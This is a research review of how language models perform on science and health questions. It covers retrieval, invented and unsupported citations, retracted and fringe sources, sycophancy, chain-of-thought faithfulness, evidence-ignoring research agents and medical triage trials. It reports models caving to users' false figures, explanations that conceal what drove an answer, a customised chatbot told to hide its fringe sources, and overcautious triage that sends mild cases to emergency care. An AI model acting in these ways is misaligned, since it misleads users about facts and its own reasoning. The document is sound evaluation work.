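Restricting the sources did not prevent every error. All three versions gave 2030 to 2052 as the period when warming would reach 1.5°C, a range from a 2018 IPCC report. The 2021 report, which ChatClimate could search, put the central estimate in the early 2030s for most scenarios. It also mentions the older range, so the search may have retrieved the outdated figure from there.

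### Search at expert level

In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' answers depend on finding the right document. They used Conservation Evidence, a database that summarizes studies of whether conservation actions work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,867 four-option questions from these summaries, and ten models answered them.

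The researchers compared keyword search, search by meaning and a hybrid of the two. Keyword search looks for the question's words and can miss a document that uses different ones. Search by meaning, which the system tested at NASA also used, can often find such a document. The hybrid took the five best results from each, then used a small language model to pick the best two.

| What GPT-4o received with the question | How often this included the right summary | GPT-4o's accuracy |
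|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 69.8% |
| Two summaries from keyword search | 61.8% | 83.2% |
| Two summaries from search by meaning | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| Two summaries from hybrid search | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| The right summary and an irrelevant one | Always | 94.4% |
| The right summary only | Always | 95.3% |

An irrelevant summary lowered GPT-4o's score by only about one point, so failing to retrieve the right summary was a bigger problem than retrieving a distracting one. When hybrid search missed the right summary, GPT-4o was right about 69% of the time, by a rough calculation: (0.902 − 0.832 × 0.944) / 0.168. That is almost exactly its score with no documents. It seems to have answered from its training, and a user would have had no sign that the search had failed.

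Six members of the team behind the database then answered 45 carefully checked questions with the database open, averaging 94.8%. With hybrid search, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each scored 97.8%, or 44 out of 45, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Hybrid search found the right summary 88.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the experts, who took a median of about two minutes and 20 seconds per question.

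The models were therefore as good as experts at looking up an answer that was usually in a single document. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had a similar advantage when it scored 89.3% on IPCC confidence labels with search. The study did not test whether models can weigh several conflicting studies or advise on an action that nobody has tried in a particular place.

Search is harder without a curated database. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) found that most leading models extracted data well from papers the researchers supplied. When the models had to find the papers themselves, they missed some and invented others.

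### Sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because a real source does not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, adds a third kind of failure, where the source does not suit the user's situation. For example, a sound trial in adults may support a claim about a drug's dose but be a poor guide for a parent asking about a child.

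*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems gave in answers to research questions. The study counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented. In CLINB, where models had to give references from memory, the range was 10% to 25%.

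The paper describes its figures as lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

Two of the systems were research agents, which search many times and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. The difference comes from Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems, so the result doesn't show that research agents in general invent more links.

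Rao and colleagues also tested three models on questions from 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate in mathematics was 4.0%. Some of the dead links had once led to real pages, but a patient still cannot use them to check the advice.

Software can at least detect dead links easily. When the researchers gave the same three models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%, by the paper's main count. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked it or charged for access.

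### Real sources that do not support the claim

Even when a link works, someone has to read the page to check that it supports the claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that automates this check for medical answers by comparing each statement with its cited source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. In an early version of the study, GPT-4's judgements of whether a source supported a statement matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

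The figures for whole answers sound worse partly because one unsupported statement fails an answer. Such a statement may still be true, but a patient who follows the link will not be able to confirm it, and may trust it more because it has a citation.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, then used a model to judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for six of the models.

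| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models do not always cite more accurately. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than the versions they replaced. The table also shows that clicking on a link to check that the page is on the right subject is a poor test of a citation. GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a page on the right subject, but more than half of the time the page did not support the claim.

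The scoring was strict, and the true rates of support may be higher. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without one, including sentences the citation was not meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Longer passages between citations could also have lowered the scores because of how the software assigned sources to sentences.

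The way research agents divide their work is another possible explanation. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, a planner program divides up the question, several researcher programs each write a one-page note, and a writer program combines the notes into a report. The writer works from notes, so it can repeat a researcher's mistake or attach a claim to the wrong source. In the study, people check sentences against the notes without opening the web pages. This helps locate the writer's mistakes, but a sentence that accurately repeats a false note would pass.

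Even a sentence that matches its source can be wrong if the source is unreliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, to the passage, to the reliability of the source.

### Retracted and fringe papers

Journals retract papers for reasons such as fraud, serious mistakes and plagiarism. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, takes retractions and other concerns about a paper into account when rating it. The researchers chose 217 widely publicized papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had attracted serious concerns. They gave the model each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research each time.

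None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. About 73% of the papers received an average rating between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading", the highest rating). Only eight papers first drew serious concerns after the model's training data ended, so the training cutoff explains little of the result.

The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the replies were at least partly positive, and only 1% called a claim false. The model endorsed one claim every time, though it came from a paper on "the earliest known species of cheetah" that a journal had retracted in 2012 because the fossil was a forgery. The model was more careful about some health claims, including three about COVID-19.

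A retracted claim can still be true, and about a fifth of the positive replies called the claim only partly true. The model also could not search the web, where it might have found the retraction notices. Those notices could have affected its ratings. For two papers, the researchers mistakenly supplied the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and the model evidently reacted to it, with average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13.

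Asking a chatbot to look for retractions may not be enough, however. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes later research that found models unreliable at this task.

A model can also give bad answers because someone has told it to trust bad sources. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two customized versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1. One covered gravitational waves and the other the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative physics, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal where they came from.

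One question was whether the constant can be derived from the best way to pack objects together. Physicists know of no connection. Ordinary GPT-5.1 replied that the idea had no theoretical basis, and two physicists scored its answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The customized version explained how to derive the constant from packed spheres, and both physicists scored that answer zero. Across the questions, ordinary GPT-5.1 mostly scored 7 to 9 and the customized versions mostly scored 0 to 2.

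The study does not show that GPT-5.1 would choose fringe papers on its own, since it was following instructions. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions. But choosing the papers took only about ten hours per topic, nobody had to retrain the model, and a new user would not see the instructions. Telling ChatClimate to rely only on the supplied documents kept it from inventing Scottish glaciers, but much the same instruction led GPT-5.1 to produce confident nonsense when the documents were bad.

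### When the user disagrees

Models also tend to agree with users' beliefs, even against the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. *EcoEval*, a 2025 benchmark by Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, tested this by asking leading models for climate figures in questions that suggested a wrong number.

The models moved toward the user's number in 32% of cases when it was half the true value, 19% when it was double, and 11% when it was half the true value with the sign reversed, which was often absurd. In a second test, the user objected after the model had answered. The models changed their answer 8% of the time when the user simply doubted it and 23% of the time when the user cited a figure twice as large.

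In one exchange, Llama 4 Scout correctly answered that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010. When the user claimed to have read that the figure was 180, the model produced a meaningless calculation and concluded that 180% seemed correct.

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 nano gave in to the user more than half the time, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in least often. Each percentage is based on about 180 replies across all models, or roughly 20 per model, so the ranking is approximate. On 20 simple yes-or-no questions, a user's false belief made little difference, and some models did better after hearing it.

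Lechtenbörger and colleagues had switched off search, so the models could rely only on their training. Koneru, Joe and colleagues tested whether models resist user pressure better when they are given the evidence (*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, 2026). They gave 19 small models 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires, and asked them to choose the confidence level that its authors had given each claim (very high, high, medium or low).

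The models received one of four amounts of text:

- the claim alone;
- the claim and a description of the evidence;
- both of these and a description of the research gaps;
- all of this and the authors' explanation of their confidence level.

The user also took one of four approaches. In the neutral approach, the user just asked for the level. In the other three, the user called the evidence weak, questioned whether the rating was too high, or claimed that several researchers disagreed with it. The user always pushed for a level far from the right one, such as "low" when the authors had chosen "high". Combining the texts and approaches gave 16 conditions.

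When the models had no evidence and the user cited other researchers, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell only from 31.8% to 28.3%, but it dropped to 14.7% when the user questioned the rating. The table shows how accuracy changed with more text when the user cited other researchers.

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the authors' explanation too |
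|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Giving the models evidence made Mistral and Qwen much firmer, but it made Llama and Gemma give way more often. Gemma dropped ten points when the evidence was described and only five more when research gaps were also mentioned. Koneru and colleagues nonetheless emphasize the harm from mentioning gaps, which may give a model a reason to side with a doubtful user.

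The results in the last column are the most worrying. The authors' explanation describes their confidence in the same standard terms the models had to choose from, yet the models did little or no better than always answering "high", which would have been right 53.9% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 32B reached 66.5%.

Larger models did not always resist pressure better. Under the same pressure and with no evidence, the versions of Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters got every claim wrong. The smallest version, with 270 million, scored 54.2% with or without pressure. Always answering "high" would score 53.9%, so this model was probably giving that answer almost every time, whatever the user wrote.

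The test exaggerates sycophancy in one respect. Each objection ended by asking the model to "rate it accordingly", so a model that chose "low" may have been following that instruction. Because the model could reply only with a letter, it could not add that the evidence pointed the other way.

None of the 19 models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the leading chatbots may be much firmer under pressure. The evidence on larger models is limited and mixed. GPT-5 was among the firmest in EcoEval's single-question test, but the Gemini-based assistant that helped climate scientists assess an ocean current sometimes gave in when a scientist pushed back hard.

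## Can a reader use the explanation to judge the answer?

An explanation can help an expert find a mistake, but it mostly makes other readers more confident in the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Explanations also often leave out what produced the answer. In an October 2026 test, research agents based on Claude were correct 95% of the time, but only 41% of their answers were both correct and responsive to changes in the data.

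Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation gives reasons why its answer is supposed to be correct, which may not be the reasons the model gave that answer. An explanation is faithful if it states what led the model to its answer, and useful if it helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model picks a diagnosis because it is the most common one, then writes a sound argument for it that a doctor can check, the explanation is useful but unfaithful.

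### The hint experiment

Researchers can't simply read a model's reasons from its billions of parameters, so they give it a known reason to change its answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint rather than give only other reasons for C.

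Turpin and colleagues found this kind of rationalization in 2023, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). Anthropic then tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

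Those models are now old, and the rate varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion. The paper also cites evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in models that anyone can download. Many chatbots show only a summary of the chain of thought, so their users may be reading the less faithful text.

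Few users plant hints, so a low rate of mentioning them does not show how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions on ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its arguments is wrong, and something other than the rivers' lengths may be driving the answers. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were still not entirely faithful.

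### Research agents that ignore their results

Agents leave a long written record of their work. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara, Krishnan, Jablonka and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific areas. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025. In one task, the agent had to identify the ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents and running flame tests.

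Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of the records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on. On 25 records that experts also labelled, they and the model agreed about 96% of the time. The sample covered 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

| What the record contained | Share of records |
|---|---|
| A result that the agent obtained and then ignored | 68% |
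| A claim that the agent never tested | 53% |
| A belief that the agent revised because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

A record counted toward the first row if the agent ignored even one result. The 26% is a share of all the records, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent. The labels are also based only on what the agents wrote, and an agent might use a result without mentioning it.

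Ignored results are also not a reliable sign of a wrong answer. Agents ignored results most often (82%) in routine work such as setting up simulations, where they did best, and least often (60%) in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. On the hardest versions of two of those hypothesis tasks, even the best agent scored below 60%. A reader who judged the answers by how scientific the records looked would often have trusted wrong ones.

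Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested more directly whether an answer depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. They ran the same agents on 18 questions about gene activity in different cell types, using several versions of the data. One version lacked the evidence that decided the question, and another supported a different answer.

The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and switched when the evidence supported a different answer. Only 41% of answers met all three conditions.

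For one run, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, a gene used to identify the cells that line blood vessels, from the dataset. The agent wrote that the gene was missing, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". Its answer received full marks on the benchmark. A reader could tell from the explanation, but not from the score, that the answer had not come from the data.

A reader cannot tell from a single record whether an agent's answer depended on the evidence. Zhang and Li prove that two agents could write identical records on the original data and still respond differently to a change in that data.

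Models sometimes seem to answer from background knowledge rather than from the data. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Keeping the familiar answer would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what a new dataset showed. It is not always poor judgement, though, because biologists might also trust a textbook over one strange dataset.

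### The right diagnosis with the wrong reasons

In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025, cited by Ferdinan and colleagues) tested six models on patients with joint pain at a hospital in India. One reasoning model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, with 95% accuracy, although 68% of its reasoning was clinically wrong.

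The original evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. None of the six models tested was a reasoning model. About 85% of the patients in the dataset had the disease, so a program that always diagnosed it would have been right about 85% of the time. Maharana and colleagues tested accuracy on 60 patients, but specialists rated the explanations for only ten. The table shows the results for those ten.

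| Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash: right diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash: fully correct explanation | GPT-4o: right diagnosis | GPT-4o: fully correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| With records of past patients | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Two agents with records | 90% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Three agents with records | 60% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

On average, 30% of these explanations were fully correct, so the 68% probably includes explanations with only minor flaws. Based on the published figures, about half of Gemini's explanations had more than minor flaws, which is still a poor result.

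The explanations also could not show how the models had reached their diagnoses, because the instructions for writing them already contained the diagnosis. In one case, Gemini listed "a prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis" as a reason to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis. The patient's form mentioned earlier joint pain but no earlier diagnosis, so Gemini had apparently used the diagnosis in its instructions as evidence for that same diagnosis. It also counted pain that got worse with activity and better with rest as evidence of the disease, although its instructions described the opposite pattern.

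In *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons*, a follow-up with newer models, three rheumatologists rated explanations for 50 cases (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The number of correct explanations ranged from 6 for QwQ, a reasoning model, to 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also in the first study. The best diagnostic accuracy was 82%, slightly below the share of patients in the dataset who had the disease (84%).

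The same group got a much better result with a related system when it asked raters a different question. *Sara* (Maharana, 2025) reports that rheumatologists and medical interns found 92% of that system's explanations "actionable". An explanation can be good enough to act on and still contain a mistake, so the two results need not conflict.

### What explanations do to readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured whether ordinary readers can tell good answers from bad ones. In the study, 301 people saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions or to trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

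People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. They also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' usual explanations on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about whether the answers were right.

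Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". But longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

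Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not judge the answers significantly better than others did. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers and followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The study probably overstates how far ordinary users overrate chatbots. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a better chatbot would reasonably expect higher accuracy. But the choice of questions cannot explain why longer explanations raised users' confidence without improving their judgement.

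### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether sources help readers more than explanations do. In their main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The participants did not know that half of its answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either by itself or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

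| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so when people saw only an answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both. Adding sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good aid to judgement should.

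Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click any of the source links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and relevant, whereas leading models often cite pages that don't support their claims.

People were more cautious when an explanation visibly contradicted itself, agreeing with wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when there was no contradiction. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap. Laypeople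 would also find a contradiction harder to spot in a medical or climate answer than in one about populations.

Whether an explanation improves people's answers overall depends on how often the model is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered correctly about 63% of the time with the bare answer, 69% with sources and 72% with an explanation. The explanation would have helped most because people are more likely to follow the model when they see one, and the model would usually have been right. But the explanation would still have made them slightly worse at catching the model's errors.

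### When an explanation helps

Ferdinan and colleagues argue that an imperfect explanation is better than none in high-stakes work because experts can audit it. A doctor can check whether a treatment plan accounts for drugs the patient must not take, even if the explanation does not describe how the model arrived at the plan. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this argument does not extend to readers who cannot audit the explanation.

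*Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) audits the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The model diagnosed 93% of the cases correctly, and the researchers read its reasoning on the rest to find where it had gone wrong. They caution that calling these faults human-like errors of thought is somewhat speculative. Ferdinan and colleagues cite this study among those that link longer reasoning to more errors. Hard questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, but a long chain of thought is still no reason for extra confidence. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study tended to treat length as such a reason.

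Sometimes the explanation is more accurate than the answer. In *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification* (2023), GPT-4 often answered "yes" and then gave reasons that implied "no". When the researchers followed the reasons instead, its results improved significantly. A reader who notices such a mismatch should check the answer.

Developers can also make explanations more informative by including the model's uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by analyzing only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In those cases, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside an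 experiment, they could have looked up the answer or asked an expert.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter record for research agents, in which the agent must link every change of belief to specific evidence. An ordinary planning agent in the same study never explicitly revised a belief based on the evidence it had collected. With the stricter record, a scientist can check each link without reading the whole log. But the agent still assigns its own levels of belief, so the record alone cannot prove that the evidence changed the answer.

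## What happens when members of the public rely on the answers?

A model can answer medical questions well and still be of little help to the person asking. In a large British trial from 2024, people using chatbots were no better than people using their usual sources at deciding what care a patient needed, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Tests of newer models mostly measure the advice rather than what users would do with it.

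*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The trial examined this same stage.

### The British trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and published their analysis plan in advance. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses. In one, a student develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

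Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to a chatbot using GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can search the web. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website, most often the site of Britain's National Health Service. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
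|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these chatbots | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded somewhat less than half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Overall, participants chose it correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

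The gap between the models' 95% and the participants' 34.5% makes the chatbots look more useful than they were. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favored long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care matters more to a patient, and the models alone got it right only 56% of the time, so even someone who followed their advice perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place.

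### How the right answer got lost

When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so 66% to 73% of the time, and participants included one in at most 34.5% of their final answers. More of the drop therefore came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

Part of the early loss occurred because users left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest other causes.

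Participants later lost accuracy when they had to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

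Small differences in wording also led to opposite advice, and a layperson has no way of knowing which words will matter. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One got advice to rest in a dark room and take painkillers, while the other, who had written that the headache was sudden and the worst ever, got advice to go to the emergency room.

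Tests without human participants would have missed most of the difficulty people had using the models. In some scenarios, models scored above 80% on related medical exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using them gave a correct answer. Bean and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

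The participants, though, were paid £2.25 to act as patients. A person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave out more. The trial also covered only common illnesses and used models from 2024.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would benefit. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) give some reason to doubt even that newer models will do better. Their paper, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases that people had described in an online community. For each case, the models chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and staying at home. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 74% and did not improve overall with newer releases. In earlier studies cited in *Evaluating digital triage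 symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, laypeople were right 47% to 62% of the time, although on different cases.

GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, gave 217 wrong answers out of 450, and all but one of them were too cautious. Only 130 of the 450 answers concerned people who could stay at home, so at least 86 of the overcautious answers must have recommended emergency care for someone who needed only an appointment. Too much caution is usually safer than too little, but it takes patients' time and money and fills emergency departments. The test provides little evidence about missed emergencies, because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies.

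A chatbot that asks questions can recover some of the facts that users leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. On average, those four were about 28% more accurate at including the right diagnosis among their top five.

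For 517 of the conversations, other clinicians read the transcript and made their own lists of possible diagnoses, which were less accurate than the chatbot's. But these clinicians could not question the patient, and accuracy was judged against the diagnosis the user reported having received. Breda and colleagues also did not measure what users concluded or did. The result suggests a remedy for missing facts, but a user given five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously.

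### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. It rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were.

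That figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). After the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four more obvious ones.

| Emergency | Answers that did not send the patient to the emergency room |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements such as blood oxygen | 13 of 16 |
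| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

Over all six illnesses, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of its general miss rate, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers picked. One reviewer also objected in the peer review file that the 16 versions of a case hardly changed the advice, so they add little independent evidence. The safer conclusion is that the chatbot recognized textbook emergencies but underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack that was still getting worse.

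It was also too cautious with mild problems, sending 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor. A banner offering a suicide helpline appeared inconsistently. In one case, where a patient had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations, but when the researchers added normal medical details such as laboratory results, it appeared in none.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a fuller reply in Medical Economics, the company said that patients would normally answer follow-up questions instead of getting a verdict on a single message. The test did forbid follow-up questions, but the British trial allowed a full conversation and its participants still did worse than the models alone. OpenAI's objection therefore does not show that real users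 would be safer.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, the models missed 17% of the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies. They missed 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. With the same rewording, they missed 21% when they had to answer by choosing one letter.

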